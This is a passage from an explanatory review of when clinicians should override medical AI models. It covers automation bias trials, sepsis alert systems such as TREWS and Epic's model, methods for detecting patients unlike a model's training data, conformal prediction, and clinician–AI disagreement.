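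An ideal combination of the radiologists' judgements and the AI's would have been more accurate than either alone. Since the radiologists did not combine them well, the researchers calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. One of the researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, has since argued publicly for dividing the work this way. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) quotes him as saying that radiologists are "stuck between distrust and dependence".

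Some clinicians distrust a model and others depend on it, even within one small group. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) had nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Without the model, their estimates were wrong by 23.5 days on average. Seeing the model's estimates reduced their error to 15.7 days, but the model alone was wrong by only 9.4 days, so they would have done better on average by copying it. Two participants agreed with the model every time, while another agreed with it for fewer than a third of the images. Showing how the model had reached its estimate made no significant difference on average, and some participants became less accurate. However, clinicians do not normally estimate fetal age by eye, so the participants had little relevant expertise with which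 to correct the model.

### Following wrong advice

Overrides can also protect patients from a bad model, and experiments on automation bias test how well they do so. The best known is reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, which Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time.

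A standard model raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. When the researchers added images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased models, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the starting level. The images highlighted irrelevant areas, which could have helped clinicians spot the bias, but most did not.

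A more recent randomised trial tested whether training and free choice protect doctors from flawed AI advice. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. The physicians worked through six invented cases with optional suggestions from ChatGPT. One group's suggestions were free of errors, while the other's included clinically significant mistakes inserted by the researchers. About 70% of participants consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician, and the group with flawed advice scored significantly lower, about 73% compared with 85%.

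The trial shows that neither the training nor the freedom to ignore ChatGPT fully protected the physicians from errors in its advice. But it compared bad advice with good advice, so we can't tell how they would have done with none.

Both experiments gave participants far more bad advice than a good model would. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which errors were rare. It analyses 5,264 diagnoses that pathologists made with AI. Compared with their diagnoses without it, 477 (9.1%) changed from wrong to right and 32 (0.6%) from right to wrong. The model was wrong in 120 cases, and 12 diagnoses met a strict definition of harm from adopting its error. Automation bias did occur, but the pathologists gained about 15 correct diagnoses for each one they lost. This net gain depends on the model's low error rate and could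 become a net loss in a hospital where the same model performed badly.

### Clinicians and models as a team

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest review of human–AI teams, combines 370 results from 106 experiments in medicine and many other fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, tended to show gains.

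People and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The override formula would predict this pattern if clinicians' ability to spot errors does not keep pace with the model's accuracy.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar pattern with language models in a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues. Physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but neither arrangement was clearly better than the AI alone.

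The evidence suggests that adding a model will often help a hospital that now relies on clinicians alone. Whether the clinicians' overrides help is a separate question, since the model alone might have done better still.

Field studies also mostly answer the first question. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a language model that checked their notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, which they were free to ignore. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool than among those without it. The two groups' patients did not differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better. OpenAI, which makes the model,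 took part in the study.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 463,094 women screened for breast cancer in Germany, where radiologists could choose whether to use AI for each examination. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and did not call more women back for further tests when they used it.

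If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, the software prompted the radiologist to look again and either keep or change the original judgement. These second looks led to 204 cancer diagnoses that would have been delayed if the radiologists had kept their first judgement. The women were not randomly assigned, and the radiologists' choice of when to use AI may have affected the comparison. Reading a scan for one disease is also a much narrower task than managing a patient with several diseases.

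### A transfusion calculator

A high rejection rate is hard to interpret, as the blood utilization calculator used at a university hospital in Wisconsin shows. It recommends how many units of red blood cells an adult needs to reach a target the clinician has chosen. Doctors often order more blood than necessary, and too much can overload the heart or injure the lungs. Choudhury, Asan and Medow (2022), in *Clinicians’ Perceptions of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Blood Utilization Calculator*, note that patients reached the target in more than 96% of transfusions prescribed with the calculator's help, yet clinicians often rejected its recommendations.

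The researchers interviewed ten regular users. They tended to trust the calculator when it matched what they already thought, and usually asked a senior colleague or followed their own judgement when it didn't. A tool that clinicians follow only when it agrees with them cannot correct their errors. But several interviewees had sometimes reconsidered. One recalled teams that had planned to give two units but decided the calculator was right when it recommended one.

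Some clinicians also used the calculator for patients it was not designed for, including children and people with sickle cell disease. They then had to work around it to order the blood they needed, which led some of them to think badly of the tool. Rejecting its advice was reasonable for these patients, but probably not for an ordinary adult when the reason was a habit of ordering two units.

Counting both kinds of rejection together could hide a serious problem. In a hypothetical set of 100 rejections, the choice was always between one unit and two. Sixty concerned ordinary adults, for whom the calculator was right 80% of the time, and 40 concerned patients outside its scope, for whom it was right 10% of the time. Overall, the calculator was right in 52 cases and clinicians in 48, although clinicians made 36 more errors than the calculator among the ordinary adults and 32 fewer among the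 others. The hospital could keep the benefit and avoid most of the harm by switching the calculator off for patients outside its scope and questioning the remaining rejections.

### The TREWS sepsis system

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, is a machine-learning model that alerts clinicians to possible sepsis. Clinicians responded to it far more often than to most alerts. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) report in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* that TREWS produced 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of these alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated.

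Judging whether the other 62% were good or bad overrides would require an independent check of how many patients whose alerts were dismissed had sepsis. If a clinician's confirmation is also the measure of whether an alert was right, every dismissal is correct by definition.

Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals. The interviewees described TREWS as a "second pair of eyes" and said they followed their own judgement when they disagreed with it. An emergency physician also made the information claim, saying the system "can't help you with what it can't see". None of them fully understood the model, but they used it anyway. They cared more that colleagues had recommended it, that researchers had tested it on patients like theirs, and that they could check an alert at the bedside. The developers had made checking easier by delaying each alert until there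 was a sign of organ damage, so clinicians rarely had to act on a prediction they could not verify.

A separate study by Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022), *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis*, examined deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

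The comparison is between patients whose alerts got a quick response and patients whose alerts got a slow one or none, so it does not prove that the alerts saved lives. Quick responses may also go to patients who would have done better anyway. A clinician can confirm an alert at once for a patient with a fever, low blood pressure and an obvious infection, and may already have suspected sepsis. A patient with vague symptoms takes longer to diagnose and may be more likely to die however fast the staff respond. On a short-staffed ward, the rest of the patient's care may be late as well as the confirmation.

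An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Of 1,000 patients with sepsis, 600 have obvious symptoms and a 10% risk of death, and 400 have vague symptoms and a 20% risk. Prompt confirmation does not change any patient's risk, but clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and only 40% of the vague ones.

| | Prompt confirmation | No prompt confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with obvious symptoms (deaths) | 480 (48) | 120 (12) |
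| Patients with vague symptoms (deaths) | 160 (32) | 240 (48) |
| Overall death rate | 12.5% | 16.7% |

Prompt confirmation of an alert can appear to reduce deaths by about four percentage points even if it does nothing. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were and for other recorded differences, which removes some of this distortion. They could not adjust for unrecorded factors, such as how obvious the sepsis looked at the bedside. The alerts may well have helped, because early antibiotics can save lives in sepsis, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

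### Data that would settle the question

To estimate m for real overrides, a hospital would have to record the model's output, the clinician's decision, the reason for it and the time of each. It would also need to record the clinician's judgement before the output appeared, at least for a sample of patients, to distinguish independent agreement from automation bias. Reasons should be specific enough to check, such as "patient takes blood thinners" or "blood sample contaminated". The hospital should analyse overrides separately by reason, because those based on a new fact may help patients even if those based on a general impression do not.

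The hospital would then have to link these records to patients' outcomes, but treatment makes those outcomes hard to interpret. If a model predicts a low risk of sepsis, and a clinician gives antibiotics anyway and the patient recovers, the clinician may have caught a case that the model missed or may have treated a patient who didn't have sepsis. Independent reviewers can settle some of these cases from later test results, provided they don't know which prediction was the model's and which was the clinician's.

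The rest need suitable controls. The simplest are patients with the same risk score and similar records whose clinicians followed the model, but these patients may differ in whatever prompted the override. Comparing shifts, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer did, is better if some clinicians override much more often than others and patients reach them more or less by chance. A randomised trial would be the most reliable method. A hospital could require a second opinion before a random selection of overrides take effect, except in emergencies, and compare outcomes between the two groups of patients.

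Such a study would need about 400 overrides with a known correct answer to estimate m to within five percentage points, and the hospital would need that many for each reason it wanted to judge separately. Detecting a difference in deaths would take many more. Clinicians would also have to give their reasons honestly, which they may not do if they fear that an employer or a court will use the records against them.

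## Patients unlike those the model was trained on

Clinicians in Wisconsin had good reason to reject the transfusion calculator's advice for children and people with sickle cell disease, because its developers had not designed it for those patients. A model's training distribution is the range and mix of patients whose records developers used to build it. An out-of-distribution patient differs from those patients in ways that make the model's output unreliable. If clinicians or software could spot such patients in time, hospitals could follow the model more confidently for everyone else.

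### How a patient can be out of distribution

A patient's record differs most plainly from the training data when it contains an extreme value unlike any the model has seen, such as a weight of 260 kilograms or a temperature mistyped as 370 instead of 37.0. A combination of values can be just as unusual even when each value is common. Many patients are 25 years old and many have failing kidneys, but a model built in a general hospital may have been trained on very few 25-year-olds with failing kidneys.

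Developers also leave some patients out deliberately. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, and Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, trained models on intensive care records to predict death in hospital. Both teams excluded patients who stayed for less than 48 hours, so the training data included nobody who died on the first day. The exclusion is sensible for research, but a hospital that ran such a model on every patient would also get risk figures for the kind of patients who were excluded, and those figures would look the same as the rest.

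Hospitals and diseases change as well. Ulmer and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, which produced combinations of symptoms that may not have appeared in the records used to train existing models. On a smaller scale, a new laboratory machine or admissions policy can also make patient data differ from the training records. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for sepsis, lists differences in patients, medical practice and data quality as reasons why models often work less well in a new hospital.

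Some changes don't show in the patient's data. Suppose a new drug halves deaths from a disease. Patients look the same on admission as before, but the old model now predicts twice their actual risk of death. Software that checks whether a new patient resembles earlier ones won't detect the change. The hospital can discover the problem only by comparing predictions with outcomes, which may take months.

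### Why a model can be confident and wrong

A model is confident when it gives a probability close to 0% or 100%. This says nothing about how many similar patients were in its training data, as an invented example shows. White blood cells fight infection, and their number often rises in sepsis. A developer fits a simple model to patients with between 4,000 and 20,000 white cells per microlitre of blood. If w is the count in thousands, the model gives the odds of sepsis as

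p / (1 − p) = e^(−5 + 0.25w)

| White-cell count (thousands) | Predicted probability of sepsis |
|---|---|
| 8 | 5% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 40 | 99.3% |
| 60 | 99.995% |

No patient in the training data had a count of 40 or 60. The formula extends the trend to such counts, and its answer becomes more certain the further they are beyond the data.

Ulmer and colleagues explain that neural networks have much the same problem. A network divides the space of possible patients into regions, such as "likely to die" and "likely to survive". Its confidence is low near the boundary, where training patients with different outcomes lay close together, and high deep inside a region. But the regions can stretch indefinitely into parts of the space with no training patients, so a very unusual patient may land far from any boundary and get a very confident prediction. Decision trees, which sort patients by a series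 of yes-or-no questions, fail differently. If a tree's highest cutoff for the count is 15,000, a patient with 60,000 gets the same prediction as an otherwise identical patient with 16,000.

A predicted probability can be uncertain in two ways. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data there is, because similar patients have different outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too few similar patients to learn from. A 50% risk of death could mean that half of 2,000 very similar patients died, or that the model was trained on few such patients. A clinician needs to know which, because the figure is a good summary of the evidence in the first case but close to a guess in the second.

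### The Epic sepsis model

Epic developed the first version of its sepsis model from the records of three US health systems and reported that a patient with sepsis would get a higher score than one without it 76% to 83% of the time. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) later reported that the same figure was 63% across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold the study examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

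Differences between patients may not explain the whole gap, because studies also define sepsis differently. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that the definition strongly affects such results. Still, the model's performance clearly varied from place to place. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, results from outside tests of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

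That version used the same fixed weights in every hospital. In November 2022, Epic released a second version, which *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes as a large set of decision trees trained on each hospital's own records. The second version has done better, with results between 0.82 and 0.92 in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. But performance still varied widely between institutions, and most of the many alerts were false. The much lower figure of 0.53 for this version came from a test that also took muted alerts into account, so the result depends heavily on how researchers count alerts.

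Local training addresses differences between hospitals but does less for unusual patients within a hospital. It could even make predictions for them worse, because a single hospital has fewer patients with a rare disease than a network does.

### A sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2023 that Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, had received a sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia. She was sure it was wrong. After 15 years with cancer patients, she told the newspaper, "I know a septic patient when I see one" (quoted in PJ Media, 2023). She still drew blood, which could have exposed the patient to infection and added to his bill (*Nurses vs. AI*, Becker's Hospital Review). The test for sepsis was negative.

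Beebe said hospital rules required her to follow the protocol unless a doctor agreed to override it. The hospital replied that the protocol was a recommendation, and a nurse who felt strongly that it didn't make sense for a patient should use her judgement and contact the physician.

The alert came without an explanation, so she could not tell what had triggered it, but she believed the algorithm had not accounted for the leukaemia. The white-cell count is a plausible trigger, because leukaemia, a cancer of the blood-forming tissue, often makes the count abnormal without any infection. National Nurses United (2024), a nurses' union, says that the hospital's sepsis alerts came from its Epic record system, and Aquino, in an article on Epic's sepsis tool, lists the white-cell count among its fairly few laboratory inputs. The public radio station WBOI (2018), reporting on another sepsis alert,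 had already pointed out that a raised count is not a reliable sign of sepsis in someone with cancer.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. In each of two groups of 1,000 patients, 5% have sepsis and the alert detects 80% of those cases. The false-positive rate is 10% in the group of ordinary patients and 60% in the group with leukaemia.

| | Ordinary patients | Patients with leukaemia |
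|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis who trigger an alert | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Other patients who trigger an alert | 95 of 950 | 570 of 950 |
| Total alerts | 135 | 610 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 7% |

An alert raises the probability of sepsis from 5% to 30% for an ordinary patient, but only from 5% to 7% for a patient with leukaemia, which is too small a change to be of much use. The problem would barely show in the hospital's overall figures. If 2% of patients without sepsis had leukaemia, the false-positive rate for the whole hospital would be 11%, even though almost all the alerts on the cancer ward would be false.

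But the nurse's reasoning has a gap. Leukaemia and its treatment weaken the body's defences, so these patients are more likely than others to develop sepsis. If 15% of them had it, the alert would raise the probability only to 19%, but a 15% risk might be reason enough to test the patient's blood with or without an alert. The leukaemia explains why the alert is weak evidence of sepsis, but it isn't evidence that the patient is well. Beebe had to judge that from what she saw at the bedside, and we can't know from one negative test how often she would be right.

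Like a broken leg, leukaemia is a fact that a colleague can check, but it doesn't have to be left out of the model. The second version of Epic's model includes diagnoses among its inputs, but only a hospital that treats enough people with leukaemia could train it to interpret their blood counts differently.

### Distance and density scores

The most direct way to detect an unusual patient is to measure how far they are from the patients in the training data. A program can, for example, calculate the patient's average distance to the ten most similar training patients and flag the patient if that average exceeds a threshold.

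A better measure takes account of how measurements vary together. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, and haematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells, nearly always rise and fall together. Let a and b be a patient's two values, each expressed as the number of standard deviations above or below the average, and let r be the correlation between them. The Mahalanobis distance D is given by

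D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose the correlation r between the two measurements is 0.9. A patient who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a distance of about 1.5, which is unremarkable. A patient who is 1.5 above average on one and 1.5 below on the other has a distance of about 6.7. Neither value would be worrying by itself, but the combination is odd enough to suggest that the laboratory may have mixed up two samples.

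Density methods estimate how common patients like the current one were in the training data and flag the patient if there were few. An autoencoder does something similar indirectly. It is a neural network that compresses a patient's data into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. Since it has learned only the patterns in its training data, a large reconstruction error suggests that the patient doesn't fit them.

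All these scores measure whether the patient is unusual, not whether the prediction is wrong. A patient of unusual height, for example, may be far from the training data in a way that has no bearing on sepsis.

### Disagreement among models

Developers can also train several models on the same task, with different random starting points or different samples of patients, and check whether their predictions agree. The predictions should be similar for kinds of patients who were common in the training data, but may differ for those who were rare.

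Suppose five models all give a patient a 50% risk of dying. Their agreement suggests that the uncertainty is aleatoric. For another patient they give 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 95%. The average is again 50%, but the spread suggests epistemic uncertainty. A common measure of the difference is

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a prediction of 50% and 0 for a prediction of 0% or 100%. The result is 0 for the first patient and about 0.4 bits for the second.

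The method fails if the models all extrapolate in the same way. Five versions of the white-cell formula, fitted to slightly different patients, would all give a patient with a count of 60,000 a probability near 100%. Ulmer and colleagues found that combining networks mostly widens the uncertain zone around the decision boundaries and leaves large areas of unjustified confidence elsewhere.

### Conformal prediction

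Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a list of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It can be added to almost any model. The hospital sets aside n patients whose diagnoses it knows and who played no part in training. For each one, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis, so a high score means that the model did badly. It then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes as its cut-off q the one in position

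k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number

where α is the error rate the hospital will accept. The list for a new patient includes every diagnosis whose own score, 1 minus its probability, is no higher than q.

With 99 patients and an error rate of 10%, k is 90. If the 90th score is 0.70, the list contains every diagnosis to which the model assigns a probability of at least 30%. For a breathless patient with probabilities of 80% for pneumonia, 15% for heart failure and 5% for chronic lung disease, the list contains only pneumonia. If the probabilities are 45%, 40% and 15%, the list contains pneumonia and heart failure, and a clinician has to decide between them.

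The guarantee holds if the new patient is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that nothing sets the patients apart except the order in which they arrived. The new patient's score is then equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This is true even if the model is poor, though the lists will be longer.

Conformal prediction, which gives a list of plausible diagnoses, requires patients to be exchangeable, and an out-of-distribution patient is by definition not exchangeable with the others. If the model gives a patient with leukaemia a 98% probability of sepsis because of the white-cell count, the list will contain only sepsis. A short list normally signals an easy case, so the method would present a serious error as a near-certain answer.

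Even when the guarantee holds, it applies to patients on average. Suppose the list contains the right diagnosis for 874 of 950 ordinary patients (92%) and 26 of 50 transplant patients (52%). That is 900 of 1,000 patients overall, which meets the hospital's 90% guarantee even though the list misses the right diagnosis for 24 of the 50 transplant patients.

A hospital can reduce this problem by calculating a separate cut-off for each group. The formula then shows how much data a group needs. With eight transplant patients and an error rate of 10%, k is 9, but there are only eight scores. The hospital can then keep the guarantee only by listing every possible diagnosis, which means the model can't help. Listing them all is correct, but the hospital will do so only if somebody thought beforehand that transplant patients might be different.

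### Learned deferral

The methods so far use information only about the patient and the model, whereas learned deferral also uses information about the person who would take over. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes how to train a program to make a prediction or pass the case to a human expert. In the simplest form, the program defers when the expert is more likely than the model to be right about this kind of case. If the model has a 70% chance of being right and the clinician 85%, the clinician decides. If the clinician's chance is only 60%, the program makes the prediction, even though its prediction is quite uncertain.

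The rule sends clinicians the cases in which they add most, much as Alur and colleagues did with bleeding patients. But to learn this rule, the program needs many past cases that record both the correct answer and the clinician's independent judgement, and few hospitals have these. The program also learns from the same kind of patients as the model, so for a patient unlike any of them, its estimate of whether the clinician or the model is more likely to be right is also an extrapolation.

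### Tests on intensive care records

Ulmer and colleagues tested several of these methods on two large sets of intensive care records, MIMIC-III from a single hospital in Boston and eICU from many US hospitals. They trained models to predict death from the first 48 hours of data, then gave them three kinds of unfamiliar data and checked whether the models' uncertainty rose.

The first test multiplied one randomly chosen measurement by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. Most models became more confident as the values became less plausible. Autoencoders and a simple density method were among the few exceptions.

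They also removed whole groups of patients from the training data, then tested the methods on them. The groups included newborns, people with epilepsy or kidney failure, and emergency admissions. The methods recognised newborns, whose measurements differ from adults' in almost every respect, but failed with the other groups.

The models were noticeably worse at predicting deaths among emergency patients than among patients in general, and the uncertainty scores were barely better than chance at identifying these patients. This is dangerous because a hospital in this position would get poor predictions with no warning. In the third test, the researchers trained the models on one set of records and tested them on the other. The density methods readily identified patients from the unfamiliar source, but the models predicted deaths among them about as well as among patients from the training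 source. The best detectors would therefore have flagged patients for whom the models worked, and they also failed to identify emergency patients, for whom the models predicted poorly.

In a larger comparison, Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested 24 detection methods on newer records from 54,826 patients in eICU and 18,180 in MIMIC-IV, the successor to the Boston records. The table gives the probability that an unfamiliar patient got a higher novelty score than a familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column gives the results of using a simple neural network's lack of confidence as the novelty score.

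| Familiar patients | Unfamiliar patients | Best method | Network's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| MIMIC-IV, heart and vascular unit | Other units | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| eICU, white patients | Other ethnic groups | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| MIMIC-IV, over 70 | 70 or younger | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| eICU, over 70 | 70 or younger | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Software can recognise patients from a very different source almost perfectly, but it often does little better than chance with different groups from the same source. The figure of 0.13 means that the network usually made more confident predictions for unfamiliar patients than for familiar ones. A transformer, a newer type of network, avoided this reversal but did not solve the harder problem of recognising different groups from the same source.

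The "best method" column also makes the software look better than it is, because no single method came first everywhere. The method that separated the two sources perfectly when eICU was the familiar set scored only 0.32 at telling the Boston units apart. A hospital doesn't know what sort of unusual patient will arrive next, so it can't choose the method that suits them.

Some of these failures may be harmless. People of 69 and 71 are much alike, and a model trained on one group may work well for the other. But when Azizmalayeri and colleagues made a large change, multiplying a single measurement by ten, the best result was 0.84 on one set of records and 0.78 on the other.

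Another difficulty is distinguishing a familiar condition in a new setting, such as ordinary pneumonia at a new hospital, from an unknown disease. A useful detector should accept the first and flag the second. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, studied the equivalent problem outside medicine, in models that classify a new case by comparing it with a table of labelled examples. In data on hand gestures, the model's typical confidence was 98% for known gestures from familiar sources, 51% for known gestures from new sources and 76% for a gesture missing from the table. A detector that relied on confidence would therefore have flagged known gestures from new sources before the unknown one.

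The proposed remedy is to remove one source at a time from the data and score how unfamiliar its ordinary cases then appear. This shows how much unfamiliarity to expect from a new source when nothing is wrong. The method outperformed 16 others on 14 datasets, none chosen to represent hospital decisions. It assumes that the next source is typical of the same population as the earlier ones, so it still requires exchangeability, but between hospitals instead of patients.

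### When the model gives no answer

Abstention means that a model withholds its output for a case it is not suited to assess. Fortune (2024) describes a sepsis model at the University of California San Diego that monitors more than 150 variables for each emergency patient and abstains on complex cases unlike any it has processed before. It also sends no alert when another condition explains the pattern better than sepsis, which seems to be what Beebe's patient needed.

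*Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?* reports that in-hospital deaths from sepsis were 17% lower in the 145 days after the model's introduction than in the 705 days before it. The study covered more than 6,000 patients in two emergency departments. The earlier period included some of the worst months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and other aspects of care may have changed too, so the model may not account for the whole decrease. The comparison also cannot show whether abstaining made any difference.

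Many models never abstain. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, cite a 2021 finding that four widely cited medical models in use had no way to do so. They surveyed 136 US clinicians who can prescribe, three-quarters of them physicians, about AI that issues prescriptions without a clinician reviewing each one, which goes well beyond decision support. At most 5% supported it for any kind of new prescription, and support reached 23.5% only for repeat prescriptions of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions.

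About two-thirds of respondents (67.4%) would not permit such prescribing unless the AI stopped and passed the case to a clinician when its confidence fell below a set threshold. On average, they considered this arrangement safer than an AI that never passed cases on only if the confidence figures were calibrated. They rated a calibrated system 3.71 and an uncalibrated one 2.06, on a scale where 3 meant no safer. Only 5.3% wanted AI companies to set the threshold.

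The survey then described, without the technical terms, two cases that an AI had passed to a clinician. In one, the evidence supported several treatments without clearly favouring any (aleatoric uncertainty). In the other, the AI had learned from too few similar patients (epistemic uncertainty).

| What the clinician should see | Several reasonable treatments | Too few similar patients |
|---|---|---|
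| Competing options with confidence scores | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Clinical data only, no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

The shift makes sense. A list of options saves the clinician work and loses nothing when the evidence is evenly balanced, but showing a recommendation for which the model has no sound basis invites automation bias. Even in the second case, though, abstention was not the majority choice. Some clinicians would apparently rather have a doubtful suggestion they can reject than none.

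Software can meet these preferences only if it can tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart. LaRocco and colleagues consider the technical case for separating them established, but the tests on intensive care records suggest otherwise for the patients who matter most here, those unlike the patients in the training data. A model that reports high confidence when it lacks relevant training data will neither abstain nor offer options.

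The clinicians surveyed rated how responsible five parties would be if a patient had a serious reaction to a drug the AI had prescribed. In all four scenarios, the average rating was higher for the developer, regulator and health system together than for the clinician and patient together. This comparison is less informative than it looks because the second average includes the patient, whom respondents held least responsible throughout. The gap was smallest when the AI had reported low confidence and the clinician had reviewed the case and agreed. Respondents held the reviewing clinician slightly more responsible when the AI had reported low confidence than when it had reported high confidence, by 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 5. In written comments, some said they would not use AI at all if they had to answer for its mistakes.

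Most respondents came from one university hospital system, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Their answers show what these clinicians think is fair, which may differ from what a court would decide.

### Do clinicians recognise these patients better?

Clinicians have one clear advantage over the detection methods because they know how diseases work, and so can predict that a measurement will mislead before they have seen it do so. A nurse who knows how leukaemia affects the white-cell count can distrust that measurement without statistics on false alarms. She can also tell which of a patient's unusual features are relevant to the question, whereas any unusual feature can raise a distance score and so count as a reason for doubt.

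Clinicians rarely know which patients the model learned from. A patient who seems unusual to a young doctor may resemble thousands in the training data, and one who seems ordinary may belong to a group that the developers excluded. Clinicians also have difficulty noticing technical changes, such as a new scanner or a different way of coding diagnoses. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, most clinicians failed to notice that a model was biased. Software is probably better at catching corrupted data and changes in where the data comes from, and clinicians are probably better at catching medical exceptions, but separate studies of the two cannot show which catches more of a model's errors.

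For some patients, neither the clinician nor the model will do well. İlgen, Tolias and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics*, point out that databases have too little evidence on rare gene variants and under-represented populations, and that better software cannot replace the missing biological evidence. A cancer specialist may recognise that a variant is rare and still be no better than the model at predicting what it does.

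A study comparing clinicians with software would have to give them the same task. Researchers would first give clinicians a short description of the training data. For each patient, before seeing the model's output, clinicians would estimate how likely the model was to be wrong and say why, and the software would calculate its novelty score at the same point. Researchers would then check the estimates and the scores against the model's actual errors. Belonging to an unusual group would not be enough to show that the model was wrong about a patient, since it may work well for that group.

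Clinicians and software should flag the same number of patients, because either could catch more errors by flagging more people. Suppose the model is wrong about 150 of 1,000 patients, and clinicians and software each flag 100. Random flags would catch about 15 errors. If the software caught 25 and the clinicians 40, the clinicians would be better at detecting the model's errors. But the model would still be right about 60 of the patients they flagged, so by the override formula they should order a further check for flagged patients rather than reverse the prediction.

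The sample should include plenty of patients from groups the developers left out, because a random sample might contain too few to analyse. It should also include patients who look unusual but for whom the model is accurate, to test whether clinicians find too many exceptions, as Meehl warned. Clinicians should rate a random half of the cases again after seeing the output, to show whether a confident prediction leads them to drop a justified doubt. Their written reasons could also improve the software. If "has leukaemia" predicted the model's errors, the hospital could add it as a rule, so that staff would not have to notice it themselves.

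## How to decide when clinician and model disagree

A clinician who doubts a model's output still has to decide what to do for the patient, often within minutes. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a 75-year-old who arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast pulse. A scan shows a small clot in a minor branch of the lung's arteries. Blood thinners would stop the clot from growing, but the patient has kidney disease and has bled from the gut before. An experienced doctor wants to monitor the patient closely without treatment, while a model recommends a full dose of blood thinners.

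Pozzi and colleagues imagine a model that performs about as well as clinicians and that the hospital has used for over five years. Guidelines do not settle whether to treat such small clots, because the evidence is mixed.

### Peer disagreement

Philosophers have studied a simpler version of this problem. In an example from David Christensen (2007), two friends work out in their heads what each diner owes for a meal. They are equally good at arithmetic and have seen the same bill, but one gets $43 and the other $45. Philosophers call them epistemic peers, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it.

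On the equal-weight view, each friend should give the other's answer as much weight as their own, and so consider $43 and $45 equally likely until they check. Opponents reply that a friend who added correctly has good reason to keep their answer, whatever the other says. But a friend who made a mistake can feel just as sure of their calculation.

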